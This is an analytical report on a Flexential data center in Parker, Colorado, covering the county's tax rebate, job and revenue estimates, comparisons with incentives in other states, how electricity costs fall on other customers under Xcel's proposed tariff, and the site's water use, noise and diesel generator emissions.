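Hoodline's *Parker's $192 Million AI Data Fortress Rises* (2026), an AI-assisted news article, reports that the project's planning documents estimate local revenue at $1.5 million to $1.7 million a year. Most of the town's revenue from the project would come from a fee on electric bills, which the developer's forecast puts at 7%.

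Dividing the forecast by 7% gives bills of $21 million to $24 million a year. A constant load of 22.5 MW uses about 197 million kilowatt-hours a year, so the implied price is 11 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. That price is plausible for a business customer, though very large users often pay less.

The assumption of a constant load is more doubtful. With cooling, the building could draw about 29 MW, so at 11 to 12 cents it would have to average about 77% of that to meet the forecast. But colocation customers usually reserve more power than they use, and some of the space may stand empty for years.

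Flexential plans to offer only 9 MW in the first phase, starting in the second quarter of 2027. If customers used all of it and the bills fell in proportion, the fee would bring in $600,000 to $680,000 a year, or 40% of the forecast. The forecast is reasonable for a full building but much too high for the early years, so the town would be unwise to commit the money before the bills arrive.

### Permanent jobs and construction jobs

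Flexential estimated 30 to 50 permanent jobs at the 2024 hearings, a range that Hoodline still repeated in March 2026. By August the estimate had fallen to 16, which the company confirmed to KOAA. That is 47% below the bottom of the old range and 68% below the top.

The earlier range could have included security guards, contractors and tenants' staff, while the 16 could be only Flexential's own employees or the staff for the first phase. Nobody appears to have explained the change publicly. The rebate would cost $1.19 million per job with 16 jobs, compared with $380,000 to $633,000 under the earlier estimate.

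No estimate of construction jobs in Parker appears to be public. The Nevada Governor's Office of Economic Development's *Colovore Reno 1 LLC Board Packet* (2026) gives an idea of the usual proportions, estimating 16 jobs from operations and 489 from construction for a small data center near Reno. The operating payroll is about $90,000 per job per year over ten years. The construction payroll is about $70,000 per job in total, which suggests that each construction "job" is roughly a year of work.

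Construction accounts for 70% of the Nevada project's ten-year payroll but only 1.4% of its expected new tax revenue. A union local and a town treasurer could therefore disagree about when the project pays off.

In Parker, much of the construction work came before the rebate. PCL finished the structure on 17 March, Hoodline reported, almost five months before the commissioners voted. Crews still had to install power and cooling equipment. The wages also go to workers from across the Denver area, so Parker gets only some of the benefit.

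Parker's chamber of commerce claimed that the data center would attract other employers. It might attract a few companies that need their servers nearby, but most can use a data center from anywhere. Companies around Parker already had Flexential's Englewood site nearby. Cook, the Flexential vice president, said that local demand drives the company's business, which suggests that the data center followed existing employers.

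### Whether the rebate brought Flexential to Parker

Flexential chose Parker long before the county approved the rebate. Flexential (2024) announced its fifth Denver-area data center on 14 May 2024, 27 months before the commissioners voted, and Data Center Dynamics reported that it would be in Parker. By March 2026, according to Hoodline, the developer was already saying demand was strong enough to "sell the entire site today."

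An earlier promise from the county could explain this order of events, but there appears to be no public record of one. Flexential still had good reason to expect the money, because Douglas County had drafted its letter for EdgeConneX about ten weeks before Flexential's announcement. The incentive program presented to Douglas County that August also included equipment tax rebates. A company planning a data center in the county could easily have learned of the policy and budgeted for it, so the county's reputation could have influenced Flexential even though the vote came too late to do so.

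EdgeConneX's experience offers little support for that theory. None of the county's ten largest business equipment accounts in 2025 was at its building's address. The larger prospective tenant, with about $800 million of equipment, would have ranked first, well ahead of the medical device company Terumo BCT with $91 million. The list covers equipment in place on 1 January 2025, only ten months after the county drafted the letter, so the tenants may have come later.

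The Flexential rebate is also small next to the company's other costs. If the payments are equal each year and Flexential wants a 10% return, all 35 years of rebates are worth about $5.2 million to it today, less than 3% of the construction price. Electricity matters much more. At a constant 22.5 MW, a difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour changes the annual bill by nearly $2 million, more than three times the average annual rebate. Flexential passes much of its electricity cost on to tenants, but they can also compare prices between sites.

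### How often incentives change a decision

In 2018, the economist Timothy Bartik of the W.E. Upjohn Institute reviewed 30 studies of business incentives, which contained 34 estimates of how often companies would have decided differently without the money. He concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of 2% to 25% of the companies that receive them. He also thought that many of the studies overestimated the effect.

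These percentages can be used to estimate whether a rebate like Flexential's is worth offering. If the rebate brings in a data center that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the county gains the property tax on the land and building, about $494,000 a year on the assumptions above. If the company would have come anyway, the county loses $543,000. The county breaks even if there is a 52% chance that the company would go elsewhere without the rebate ($543,000 divided by the sum of the two amounts).

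Including the town and the schools changes the result a great deal, because they collect revenue from the data center but don't pay for the rebate.

| Whose revenue counts | Yearly gain if the rebate is decisive | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| County only | $494,000 | 52% |
| County and town | $2.2 million | 20% |
| County, town and schools | $4.6 million | 11% |

To come out ahead on its own, the county would need a success rate about twice the highest in Bartik's range. The county and town together could come out ahead at the upper end of that range, but only if the electric fee meets its forecast. If the fee stays at its first-phase level, they would need a success rate of about 30%. Including school revenue makes the deal look much better for residents than it is, because some of that money replaces state aid. Counting sales tax would lower all of the success rates needed.

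The commissioners could have used this calculation to make a better argument than the one they made. They also represent Parker's residents, whose children attend its schools, so they could reasonably accept a loss for the county in return for a larger gain for the town. But this argument holds only if the rebate has a real chance of changing the company's decision. Flexential's building was almost complete, so that chance was close to zero unless the company had relied on the rebate from the start.

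Data centers may respond to taxes more than the typical business in Bartik's review, because they buy so much equipment and replace it so often. In 2019, Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated that 90% of the investment by data center companies using the state's sales tax exemption would not have happened in Virginia without it, a far higher figure than the one in Bartik's review.

The two findings can both be right. Virginia's exemption applies to every purchase of equipment, and many of the companies using it run huge data centers that they can put in almost any state. Douglas County offered a colocation company with local customers a refund of only its own share of one tax, the yearly tax on equipment. Parker's 3% sales tax on a new server, which is charged once, equals about six years of the county's equipment tax on that server at its full value. Virginia's estimate is therefore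 good evidence for a state sales tax exemption but weak evidence for a county rebate.

### The Texas agreements

Texas has far more experience than Colorado with local tax breaks for data centers. The Texas Tribune found 53 local agreements covering 34 data centers (Cobler and Keemahill, *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, November 2026). Together the agreements guarantee 465 jobs, and about half of the agreements have no job requirement.

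*Texas cities and counties forgo $1 billion in taxes to data centers* (2026), an investigation reprinted by Planetizen, covers every local tax contract that the state comptroller had compiled. Its total for forgone taxes is probably too low because the comptroller does not track data centers separately, companies often use shell names, and many local governments left out the value of their deals.

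The Texas average is about $2.2 million per guaranteed job ($1 billion divided by 465), nearly twice Flexential's figure. One agreement raises the average sharply. El Paso promised Meta an 80% property tax cut for 35 years in return for 50 jobs. Officials expected the cut to be worth $550 million, or $11 million per job. Without El Paso, the Texas average falls to about $1.1 million, slightly below Flexential's.

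Even so, the comparison is skewed in Douglas County's favor. The Texas figure counts only jobs that companies must create, while Flexential's 16 jobs are only expected. The Texas companies say they expect to create many hundreds more jobs than they guaranteed. If they do, their actual cost per job will be lower.

El Paso's deal also shows how a percentage rebate can end up much larger than estimated. Meta's project was expected to cost $1.5 billion when officials signed the deal and will now cost more than $10 billion. City officials expect to keep about $16.7 million a year in property tax. If that is the 20% of the city's tax that Meta still owes, the city alone is giving up about $67 million a year. The original estimate for the whole deal averaged less than $16 million a year. Flexential's rebate is also a percentage, but its 17-acre site leaves much less room for growth.

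Texas officials defend the agreements by saying that data centers are among their largest taxpayers even after the discount. That is a good defense if the companies would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Ricardo Samaniego, El Paso County's top elected official, says Meta's lawyers told El Paso that the company would, but a company asking for a tax break has an incentive to say so. In Fort Worth, where Meta has run a data center since 2017, the city expects to rebate at least $271 million over 20 years. The city raised its property tax rate in September to help close a budget gap.

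### Whether Colorado loses projects to other states

Colorado is home to eight companies that develop data centers but build them elsewhere, The Denver Gazette reported in February. Industry leaders blamed the state's lack of tax exemptions and were at the time supporting a state bill to create incentives.

Their evidence is weaker than it sounds. The Gazette reported that none of the eight was investing in Colorado, but the same article describes CoreSite as based in Denver, where it was building DE3. Either the list leaves out CoreSite or the claim is wrong. Where a developer is based also has little bearing on where it should build, since that depends on customers, land and power. Better evidence would be a list of companies that considered Colorado and went elsewhere because of taxes. EdgeConneX's two prospective tenants might belong on it, but nobody has named them or reported where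 they went.

Nevada is a more useful comparison. It cuts a qualifying data center's equipment tax by 75% for 10 or 20 years and can reduce its sales tax to 2%, according to the Nevada Governor's Office of Economic Development (2026). To get the 10-year tax break, a company must invest at least $25 million within five years, hire ten Nevada residents and pay at least the state's average wage. Douglas County's rebate lasts longer but covers only about 29% of the combined county, town and school tax on equipment, so a company that cared mainly about taxes would still choose Nevada.

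In 2024 Nevada approved $19.3 million in tax breaks for a data center planned by Vantage, which later proposed Trident in Aurora (Nevada Governor's Office of Economic Development, *Data center plans to invest $254 million*, 2024). That is almost the same amount as Flexential received from Douglas County. The Nevada data center was expected to create about ten jobs, and the state forecast $76 million in new tax revenue over ten years. By the same calculation as for Parker, Nevada breaks even if there is a 20% chance that the tax breaks were decisive in Vantage's choice to build there. Nevada's odds look better than Douglas County's, mainly because its forecast covers much more than one government's share of the property tax. Nevada also approved the tax breaks while Vantage was still planning to build.

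Colorado has probably lost some very large projects, since subsidies attract the biggest developers, as Geller noted. But Vantage, Microsoft and QTS chose sites in Aurora without a state exemption, and Global AI bought one near Windsor. Colorado ranks 22nd in the number of data centers and 21st in population, so it has about as many as expected for its population. The ranking doesn't account for the size of the data centers, and a few hyperscale campuses elsewhere could easily be larger than all 60 of Colorado's combined.

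Winning the largest projects could be expensive. Texas's sales tax exemption, which is separate from the local agreements, will cost the state at least $1.3 billion this year, up from just over $150 million in 2023, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The increase comes from growth in data centers that the comptroller's office did not foresee three years ago. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants to abolish the exemption, says it requires a large data center to have at least $500 million of investment and 40 jobs. Flexential's building in Parker would not qualify as a large data center under those rules because it has too few jobs, more than one occupant and 1,000 square feet less than the minimum.

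## Who pays for the electricity

Data centers can also affect what everyone else pays for power. In August, Gail McDonnell told Douglas County's commissioners that with Flexential's building in Parker, "our electric bills and water bills will increase tremendously," KOAA reported. But a month later, Nathan Steele of Xcel Energy said that "data centers pay their own way," according to *Arapahoe County leaders tour data centers amid community pushback, regulations* (Harford, 2026). Either could be right, depending on whether a data center pays more or less than it adds to the utility's costs and how long it stays.

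### How one large customer changes other bills

A utility's customers pay the total yearly cost of its power plants, lines and substations, including a return on the utility's investment. Suppose a small utility has $100 million a year in these fixed costs and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so its fixed cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then starts buying 200 million kilowatt-hours a year, about as much as Flexential's computers in Parker would use at full load. The table is based on a household that uses 8,302 kilowatt-hours a year, the Colorado average that the Federation of American Scientists uses.

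| Situation | Fixed costs | Kilowatt-hours sold | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour | Household's yearly share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $100 million | 1 billion | 10 cents | $830 |
| It needs little new equipment | $105 million | 1.2 billion | 8.75 cents | $726 |
| It needs new plants and lines | $140 million | 1.2 billion | 11.7 cents | $969 |
| It leaves before repaying them | $140 million | 1 billion | 14 cents | $1,162 |

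At the old rate, the data center pays $20 million a year toward fixed costs. Other customers gain if it adds less than that to the utility's costs and lose if it adds more. The example leaves out fuel and assumes that everyone pays the same rate. Under a large-load tariff, very large users instead get special rates and contract terms. If the utility charges the data center the full $40 million for its new plants and lines, the household still pays $830, at least until the data center leaves.

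Regulators sometimes allow discounts for large customers because extra electricity sales can help everyone. In April the state's Public Utilities Commission approved such a discount for Black Hills Energy, which serves the Pueblo area. To qualify, a business must show that the discount is decisive in its choice of location, according to the commission's *Public Utilities Commission (PUC) Newsletter*. State law did not require Flexential to show that its tax rebate was decisive in this way.

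### Xcel's forecasts

Xcel expects large customers to account for two-thirds of its new demand in Colorado. It says it will need 950 MW of new generation to serve them over the next five years (The Colorado Sun, 2026).

Xcel had earlier proposed a larger expansion, asking the commission to let it add up to 14,000 MW of power plants at a cost of $22 billion. Company testimony quoted in Western Resource Advocates' *CO Data Center Webinar Slides* (2025) attributed 72% of the growth in peak demand in Xcel's main forecast to large new customers. The environmental group objected that these customers had "virtually no financial commitment to remaining in Colorado."

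The objection was a good one. In one six-month period in 2024 and 2025, seven prospective data center customers withdrew requests for a total of 4,000 MW, while more than a dozen new ones requested 3,500 MW. At the plan's average cost of about $1.6 million per megawatt, 4,000 MW of plants would have cost about $6.3 billion. If Xcel had built them and no other large customers had come, existing customers would have faced the outcome shown in the last row of the table.

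In November 2025 the Colorado Public Utilities Commission approved only about 6,000 MW. It also rejected the idea that existing customers should bear the risk of data centers that never arrive, according to its *JTS Phase 1 Written Decision Summary* (2025). Xcel may now count a large customer in its forecast only after the customer signs a contract. The company had proposed applying the protections to customers of 100 MW or more, but the commission lowered the threshold to 50 MW.

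The commission noted that Xcel was unwilling to share the financial risk that the large customers would fail to appear. So if data centers in Colorado do cover their own costs, regulators will deserve a good part of the credit.

### The proposed tariff

The commission ordered Xcel to write a large-load tariff, and the company filed one on 2 April 2026. The Colorado Sun described the tariff's main terms. Courtney Fieldman of the nonprofit Southwest Energy Efficiency Project gave the commission more detail on 19 August in *Answer Testimony of Courtney C. Fieldman* (2026).

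| Subject | What Xcel proposes |
|---|---|
| Customers covered | New customers, or expansions, of 50 MW or more |
| Before Xcel plans for them | Control of the site, signed agreements and about $600,000 in deposits and study costs |
| New equipment | The customer pays for the generation it requires and its connecting lines, plus a monthly share of upgrades that also serve others |
| Length of contract | At least 15 years, including up to five years to reach full use |
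| Minimum bill | Demand charges on at least 80% of the contracted capacity |
| Leaving early | 24 months' notice and payment of all the remaining minimum bills |
| Security | A deposit equal to six months of operations |

A demand charge is based on the most power a customer draws at one time, not on the total energy it uses. A data center that contracts for 100 MW but never draws more than 60 MW would still pay the charge on 80 MW.

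The tariff would apply only to customers who request new or expanded service after it takes effect, so it can't support Steele's claim about the data centers already operating. QTS's campus in Aurora would presumably stay on its existing rates. CoreSite's two blocked buildings in Denver would add roughly 47 to 57 MW to the first building, so they could be above or below the threshold.

Xcel wanted the tariff to take effect on 3 May, but the Colorado Public Utilities Commission suspended it on 30 April for 120 days. In June the commission admitted many parties, including Google, Walmart and a mining company worried about its power costs. It preferred to finish the hearing by 28 October, according to its *Interim Commission Decision Establishing Parties* (2026). The public could comment on 25 August and 20 October, according to the Colorado Coalition for a Livable Climate. A decision is expected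 in early 2027, according to S&P Global.

Denver and the city of Boulder are parties to the case, but Aurora is not. Being a party gives a city a say in the rates, though it cannot set them. Denver adopted its moratorium partly to get time to study the effect on utility bills, according to *The data center debate comes to Denver* (Plautz, 2026). If the commission decides on schedule, Denver's working group will know the new terms before it makes its recommendations in May.

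### What consumer and environmental groups want changed

Consumer advocates mostly welcomed the proposal. Joseph Pereira, director of the state's Office of the Utility Consumer Advocate, called it "a good framework." Danny Katz of the consumer group CoPIRG called it a good first step and said the commission now had to "check Xcel's math."

Fieldman did check some of it. Xcel modeled four cases for the cost of strengthening the wider transmission network. In one, customers using 2,000 MW would cause about $124 million a year in costs but pay only about $95 million through standard transmission charges, leaving about $29 million for someone else to pay.

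In a separate request for a general rate increase, Xcel asked for $356 million a year, which it estimated would add $9.94 to the average monthly residential bill. If Xcel spread the $29 million in the same way, the average household would pay about 80 cents more a month. If the data centers used so little power that they paid only the 80% minimum, the gap would grow to about $48 million, or $1.34 a month per household.

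These costs are real but far from a tremendous increase. The case is also extreme, since 2,000 MW is about twice the generation Xcel expects to need for large customers in the next five years. Fieldman's testimony indicates that some of the other cases produce a surplus, which would help other customers. Xcel also proposes comparing what large customers pay for transmission with the costs they cause, which could justify a surcharge on them. Fieldman replies that a later surcharge can't recover money from a customer that has already left or scaled back.

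Fieldman mainly criticizes how customers can reduce their contracted capacity partway through the contract. They pay a fee to do so, and their minimum bill and any future exit fee then fall. She argues that the total a customer can owe "shrinks with every permitted reduction."

The formula she describes does not support this. A customer with a minimum bill of $1 million a month and 60 months left on its contract owes $60 million in minimum bills. If it cuts its capacity in half, it owes $30 million in new minimum bills plus a fee of $500,000 for each remaining month, or another $30 million, so the total is the same. The total would fall short only if rates rose later and the fee didn't reflect the increase.

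Fieldman's stronger argument is that Xcel has not shown that these payments cover the cost of the equipment. If the minimum bills are too low, they stay too low however the customer divides them up. Plants and lines also last for decades, so if a data center with a 15-year contract closes in year 16 and nobody replaces it, other customers pay the remaining cost. She wants the fee tied to the equipment's unrecovered cost, and a rule against charging any shortfall to households or small businesses.

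Alexander Squires Lopez of Rewiring America, a nonprofit that promotes electric homes, wants the threshold lowered from 50 MW to 20 MW. In Squires Lopez (2026), *Answer Testimony of Alexander Squires Lopez*, he says Xcel offered no engineering or economic analysis for 50 MW and relied on a chart of other utilities' tariffs without having the data behind it. He notes that in April the organization that sets reliability standards for the North American grid proposed a 20 MW threshold for registering large computing sites. He acknowledges that the purpose of that proposal was reliability, not rates, so it supports his position only indirectly.

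The better reason for a lower threshold is that developers can design around a high one. Several 45 MW data centers on separate sites could require as much new generation as one large campus, without any of them having to sign a 15-year contract. Developers could also use on-site generators to stay under the threshold. Fieldman gives the example of a 65 MW data center with 20 MW of its own generation, which might appear to need only 45 MW from Xcel. Xcel could still have to supply all 65 MW if the generators failed. The commission's newsletter says that new customers between 20 and 50 MW "may also be subject to the tariff," so a compromise is possible.

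Both sides could benefit if data centers used less power at the busiest times. A utility needs enough plants to meet demand in its peak hours, even if some sit idle for the rest of the year. Xcel says it will encourage large customers to let it interrupt their supply for 80 to 100 hours a year. But customers that agreed would still owe the same minimum bill, and Fieldman wants them to receive a credit. This is sensible if the credit is no larger than the cost the utility avoids. Otherwise, other customers would pay the difference.

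Sarah Montalbano of the Independence Institute, a free-market research group in Denver, warns of the opposite problem in *Xcel Energy Proposes Large-Load Tariff for Data Centers*. If the terms are too strict, she argues, data centers will bypass the grid and other customers "could end up paying more, not less." Those customers would lose any contribution the data centers would have made to fixed costs. But their bills would rise above today's level for this reason only if Xcel had already built for data centers that then didn't connect, and the requirement for signed contracts makes that less likely.

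### Evidence from other states

No study appears to have measured how data centers have affected household rates in Colorado. Even nationally, it is difficult to determine how much residential customers pay and how much they benefit, according to *AI data centers* (Neuman, 2026). This is partly because bills rise for many reasons at once and partly because the new contracts have little history. State regulators approved 29 large-load tariffs in 2025, and it may be years before a big customer tests one by leaving.

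Minnesota is the closest comparison because Xcel is the utility there too. State law requires very large customers to pay the full costs they create, and in May regulators approved safeguards for how Xcel may serve them, according to the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission (2026). In June, Phillips (2026) reported in *Google Data Center Deal Will Save Xcel Energy Customers* that an agreement between Xcel and Google would save customers up to $1.5 billion over 15 years. But in October the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) warned in *Attorney General Ellison's office raises concerns about energy costs and transparency* that costs to Xcel's customers from Google's data center in Pine Island, apparently the same project, could rise into the "billions."

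Both figures are forecasts, and they depend on which plants and lines one attributes to Google. *Utilities should consider 'taking a breather' from rate cases* (Howland, 2026) reports that Joseph Sullivan, the vice chair of Minnesota's commission, is concerned that the methods for dividing these costs are becoming too complex. Colorado can expect the same dispute even if its commission adopts strong rules, because a promise that data centers will pay their full costs doesn't specify what those costs are.

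Virginia's largest utility, Dominion, asked this year for a transmission charge that would have added $2.90 a month to a typical residential bill, and regulators approved about $0.94, according to Fieldman. Data centers caused only part of that increase, and Virginia has far more of them than Colorado, so the figure is a poor forecast for Xcel's customers. It does suggest that transmission costs, which are separate from generation costs, can add only a modest amount to a household bill even in a state with a very large data center industry.

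In July, Virginia's regulators also ordered Dominion to propose rules that would make large customers pay up front for certain lines built only for them, after allowing for the revenue they bring in. Fieldman cites this as a model, but such a rule might not close her $29 million gap. Xcel's proposal already charges data centers for their connecting lines, and the gap comes from upgrades to the wider network.

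### Parker and CORE Electric

None of the terms Xcel proposed will apply to Flexential in Parker, which will buy its power from CORE Electric, a cooperative owned by its customers. Colorado's electric cooperatives generally set their own rates through boards that their members elect, so the commission's decision on Xcel will not bind CORE or the cooperative that has offered to supply Global AI in Weld County.

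Jack Faunce, the Flexential vice president who spoke at the August hearing, said the site is next to the substation that will supply it. "We have written them a check already," he said of CORE. He said Flexential is paying for all the necessary upgrades and for the lines to its building, and will pay "the full rate" for its electricity. CORE's own account of the arrangement does not appear to be public.

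If Faunce is right, CORE's other members won't have to pay for local equipment even if the data center closes or stays half empty, because Flexential has already paid for it. The short distance to the substation also reduces the amount of equipment needed.

He said less about the cost of the power itself. At full load, the building would use about 250 million kilowatt-hours a year with cooling, about as much as 30,000 Colorado households. Paying the full rate protects other members only if the rate covers what CORE spends to obtain the extra power. If it fell short by one cent per kilowatt-hour, the gap would be about $2.5 million a year, or $25 per member if 100,000 members shared it. If the rate exceeded the cost, the members would gain.

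Flexential plans to open with only 9 MW and could take years to fill the rest of the building. If CORE commits now to buying power for all of it, it will need a minimum bill like the one Xcel has proposed, or its members could pay for electricity nobody uses. KOAA's report of Faunce's remarks mentions no minimum bill, contract length or exit fee, though CORE may well have required them.

Cooperatives can go further by keeping a large customer's costs separate from everyone else's. In Virginia, a cooperative's affiliate can take on the duty to serve members that use 90 MW or more, according to CoBank, a lender to cooperatives. Flexential is too small for that arrangement, but CORE could write a contract that assigns the cost of any additional power directly to the company.

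CORE's members outside Parker have the most reason to ask about this, because they would share any shortfall, while only the town collects the fee on Flexential's electric bills. Douglas County's commissioners had no power over CORE's rates, but they could have asked to see the terms of CORE's contract with Flexential before approving the rebate.

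## Water, noise and air pollution near homes

A data center's noise and exhaust stay close to the building, though everyone who shares its utility may share its costs. The effect on neighbors depends heavily on the design. CoreSite expects DE3, its new building in north Denver, to use about 70 times as much water as Flexential's similarly sized data center in Parker.

### Two ways to cool a data center

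Almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. At DE3, chillers pass the heat to water, which flows to cooling towers. Part of the water evaporates there and carries the heat away. About 75% of the cooling water evaporates, according to CoreSite. Operators of such systems drain some of the rest because minerals build up in it.

Flexential plans to cool its Parker data center with a closed-loop system, which circulates the same fluid through sealed pipes. In most such systems, fans blow outdoor air across the pipes to remove the heat. The loop needs one large initial fill and a little topping up. Iron County, Utah, expects the initial fill for a data center proposed there to take about 8 acre-feet, or 2.6 million gallons.

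Closed-loop cooling usually takes more electricity because fans and compressors have to work harder without evaporation, which removes heat very effectively, especially on hot, dry days. According to CoreSite's *Community Questions*, the company typically uses water because it takes less power than air cooling, but it adapts each site to local resources. The Kansas Department of Commerce (2026), which promotes development, calls cooling with air alone the industry's "gold standard" in water-stressed areas. CoreSite chose water in Denver, while neighboring Aurora decided to ban evaporative cooling in future data centers.

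DE3 would use up to 230,000 gallons of water a day at full load, which is consistent with the heat its servers would produce. Servers drawing 18 MW give off 432,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a day, and evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.6 kilowatt-hours. Cooling them would therefore evaporate close to 170,000 gallons a day, or about 75% of the maximum. CoreSite expects water use to average half the maximum because its customers rarely use all their capacity at once.

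### Flexential's water figure

Jack Faunce of Flexential told the August hearing that the Parker building should use less than 600,000 gallons of water a year, mostly for bathrooms, break areas and landscaping. He said a Colorado family of four uses 125,000 gallons a year and compared the building's use to that of "five to six families," KOAA reported, though his figures work out to 4.8. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the average Colorado household, with 2.42 people, uses 64,481 gallons a year. At that rate, 600,000 gallons would supply about nine households.

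| | Flexential, Parker | CoreSite DE3, Denver |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Closed-loop | Evaporative |
| Computer capacity | 22.5 MW | 18 MW |
| Expected water use per year | Under 600,000 gallons | About 42 million gallons |
| Equivalent in average households | About 9 | About 650 |
| Source | KOAA; Flexential | CoreSite |

Faunce's estimate is plausible. Iron County expects about 670 employees to use 12.75 acre-feet of water a year, or roughly 6,200 gallons each. At that rate, Flexential's 16 workers would use about 100,000 gallons, which leaves up to 500,000 gallons for the landscaping, the tenants' staff and small losses from the cooling system.

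However, the estimate depends on the closed loop. At the Federation of American Scientists' average of 1.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour for data centers, the Parker facility would use about 94 million gallons a year at full load. If Flexential builds the system Faunce described, Gail McDonnell's prediction of much higher water bills has little basis.

Faunce's figure also leaves out the water that power plants use. A gas plant with cooling towers typically evaporates around 0.2 gallons per kilowatt-hour, a coal plant two or three times as much, and wind and solar farms almost none. If half of the Parker building's 250 million kilowatt-hours a year came from such gas plants, they would evaporate about 25 million gallons a year, more than 40 times what the building would use. That water would come from wherever the plants are, which may be far from Parker.

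Closed-loop cooling still saves water overall. Suppose it raised the building's power use by 10% of what the computers draw, or about 20 million kilowatt-hours a year. Generating all that extra electricity with gas would evaporate about 4 million gallons of water a year. Evaporative cooling would use many times that amount on site.

DE3's water use is more significant, though modest for a city. On average, the building is expected to use as much water as about 2,300 people use at home, based on Denver Water's figure of 50 gallons per person per day, cited in Capital & Main's *As States Spend Millions to Woo Data Centers*. CoreSite compares the building's maximum use with the 288,000 gallons a day used by a Palisade peach grower, but orchards need irrigation for only part of the year. The full campus could use 805,000 gallons a day, but Denver's moratorium currently blocks the two buildings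 that would use most of that water.

### Noise at the property line

The decibel scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound energy, which most people hear as about twice as loud. Noise rules usually set limits in dB(A), a version of the scale that gives more weight to the pitches people hear best.

Faunce said Flexential's studies predict 65 decibels during normal operation, which he called "less than city traffic." With the backup generators on, he expected 80 decibels at 25 feet from the property. KOAA's report gives no distance for the 65-decibel figure, so the noise at the fence could be 65 decibels or much louder.

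The noise limits in *Colorado Revised Statutes Section 25-12-103* depend on the zone and the hour, and apply 25 feet or more from the property line. For the table, both of Flexential's figures are assumed to be in dB(A) at that distance.

| Zone | 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. | 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Normal running, 65 | With generators, 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 55 dB(A) | 50 dB(A) | Over the limit | Over the limit |
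| Commercial | 60 dB(A) | 55 dB(A) | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| Light industrial | 70 dB(A) | 65 dB(A) | Within the limit by day, exactly at it by night | Over, except for short daytime runs |
| Industrial | 80 dB(A) | 75 dB(A) | Within the limit | At the limit by day, over by night |

The law allows an extra 10 decibels during the day for up to 15 minutes in any hour, so Flexential could test its generators briefly in a light industrial zone. Running them during an outage at night would put the site above every limit in the table. The limits are 5 decibels lower for periodic, impulsive or shrill noise.

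Which row applies depends on how Parker classifies the site and whether the limit is based on the zoning of the site or of the nearby homes. Douglas County sets limits by the zone the noise comes from, but its rules cover only unincorporated land. If Parker also uses the source's zone and treats the site as light industrial, Flexential would have no margin under the nighttime limit. If the limit for nearby homes applies, the sound would have to fade by 15 decibels before it reached them.

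Sound from a compact source in the open drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If Flexential's figures were for a point 100 feet from the equipment, normal noise would fall to 50 decibels at about 560 feet and generator noise at about 3,200 feet. Walls and other buildings would shorten those distances, while long rows of fans would lengthen them. By this rough calculation, Aurora's proposed 750-foot buffer would be enough for cooling equipment but far too short for generators at night.

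Parker's development code, as reproduced in Zoneomics' *Development Standards*, requires every business to follow the noise chapter of the town's municipal code. It also bans glare and recurring vibration that people can see or feel at the property line. McDonnell told the commissioners that residents can call the police about barking dogs but not about a data center. The law doesn't exempt data centers, but hearing the noise isn't enough to prove a violation. State law requires measurements that are taken in winds of 5 miles per hour or less and that consider background noise.

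### The hum that dB(A) misses

Readings in dB(A) miss much of the low hum of fans, chillers and transformers, so Weld County also has a limit of 65 dB(C). The Federation of American Scientists estimates that dB(A) under-reports the low-frequency noise of data centers by more than 10 decibels, so a building that measures 65 dB(A) could exceed 75 dB(C). The Federation says it is unclear whether Weld's dB(C) limit is right.

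A steady sound can also be more disturbing than its decibel level suggests, especially at night when traffic dies down. In West Jordan, Utah, neighbors of a data center said a constant hum and generator noise disrupted their lives, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘I literally just leave my house’* (2026). A New Jersey couple less than a mile from another data center said the noise woke them at night. Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law’* reported that many people there suspect the noise comes from gas generators that run without a permit. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to Parker, where the generators are for backup.

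Some of the higher noise figures are also poor guides to noise levels at nearby homes. AI Now Institute's *Set Permissible Noise Levels* gives a range of up to 92 dB(A) around data centers, above the 85 dB(A) at which workers need hearing protection over an eight-hour shift. The 92 dB(A) reading was most likely taken close to the equipment. The institute's preferred limits for neighbors, 50 dB(A) by day and 45 dB(A) by night, come from a North Dakota county and are 5 decibels below Colorado's residential limits.

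Claims about infrasound, which is too low for most people to hear, have weaker support. *Data Center Noise and Infrasound*, from the City of Linn Valley, Kansas, tells residents that some concerns about data center noise are legitimate but that current research does not support several widely shared claims. Audible hum alone is a good enough reason for Colorado to measure low frequencies.

### Diesel generators in Elyria-Swansea

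Data center operators promise their customers uninterrupted service. When the grid fails, batteries power the servers briefly until diesel generators start. CoreSite had installed six generators at DE3 by June and will have 14 when the building is full, according to its *DE3 Construction Update* (2026).

The Colorado Air Pollution Control Division's *Construction Permit* (2025) allows each of CoreSite's 14 engines to run for up to 500 hours a year, including no more than 25 hours for testing and maintenance. CoreSite may test only two engines at a time, between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. All 14 can run at once in an outage, although Capital & Main reported the two-engine limit as if it always applied.

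The permit's fuel limit is stricter than its hourly limit. CoreSite may burn 181,679 gallons of diesel a year, enough to run all 14 engines at full power for about 54 hours. The 14 engines can produce more than twice the power DE3's computers need. In an outage they would probably run at closer to half power, and the fuel would last about 95 hours.

Burning all that fuel at the highest emission rate in the permit would release 24.9 tons of nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone. The limit for the whole site is 25 tons. CoreSite accepted these caps to stay below the threshold for a major source of pollution, which would face stricter rules. Equinix, another data center company, similarly asked to cut its limit in Douglas County from 250 to 140 hours per engine, according to the Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment (2023).

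Actual use is normally much lower. CoreSite says generators at its other sites run for as few as 10 hours a year on average. At that rate, DE3's engines would emit at most 4.6 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. But if those hours were all tests, with two engines running at a time, engines would be running near the neighbors for about 70 hours a year.

CoreSite's neighbors include a health clinic less than a block away, an affordable housing complex above the clinic and a senior housing project, according to CPR News' *Does the AI boom threaten local air quality?* (2025). CoreSite says it received its city permit a year before the senior housing project did.

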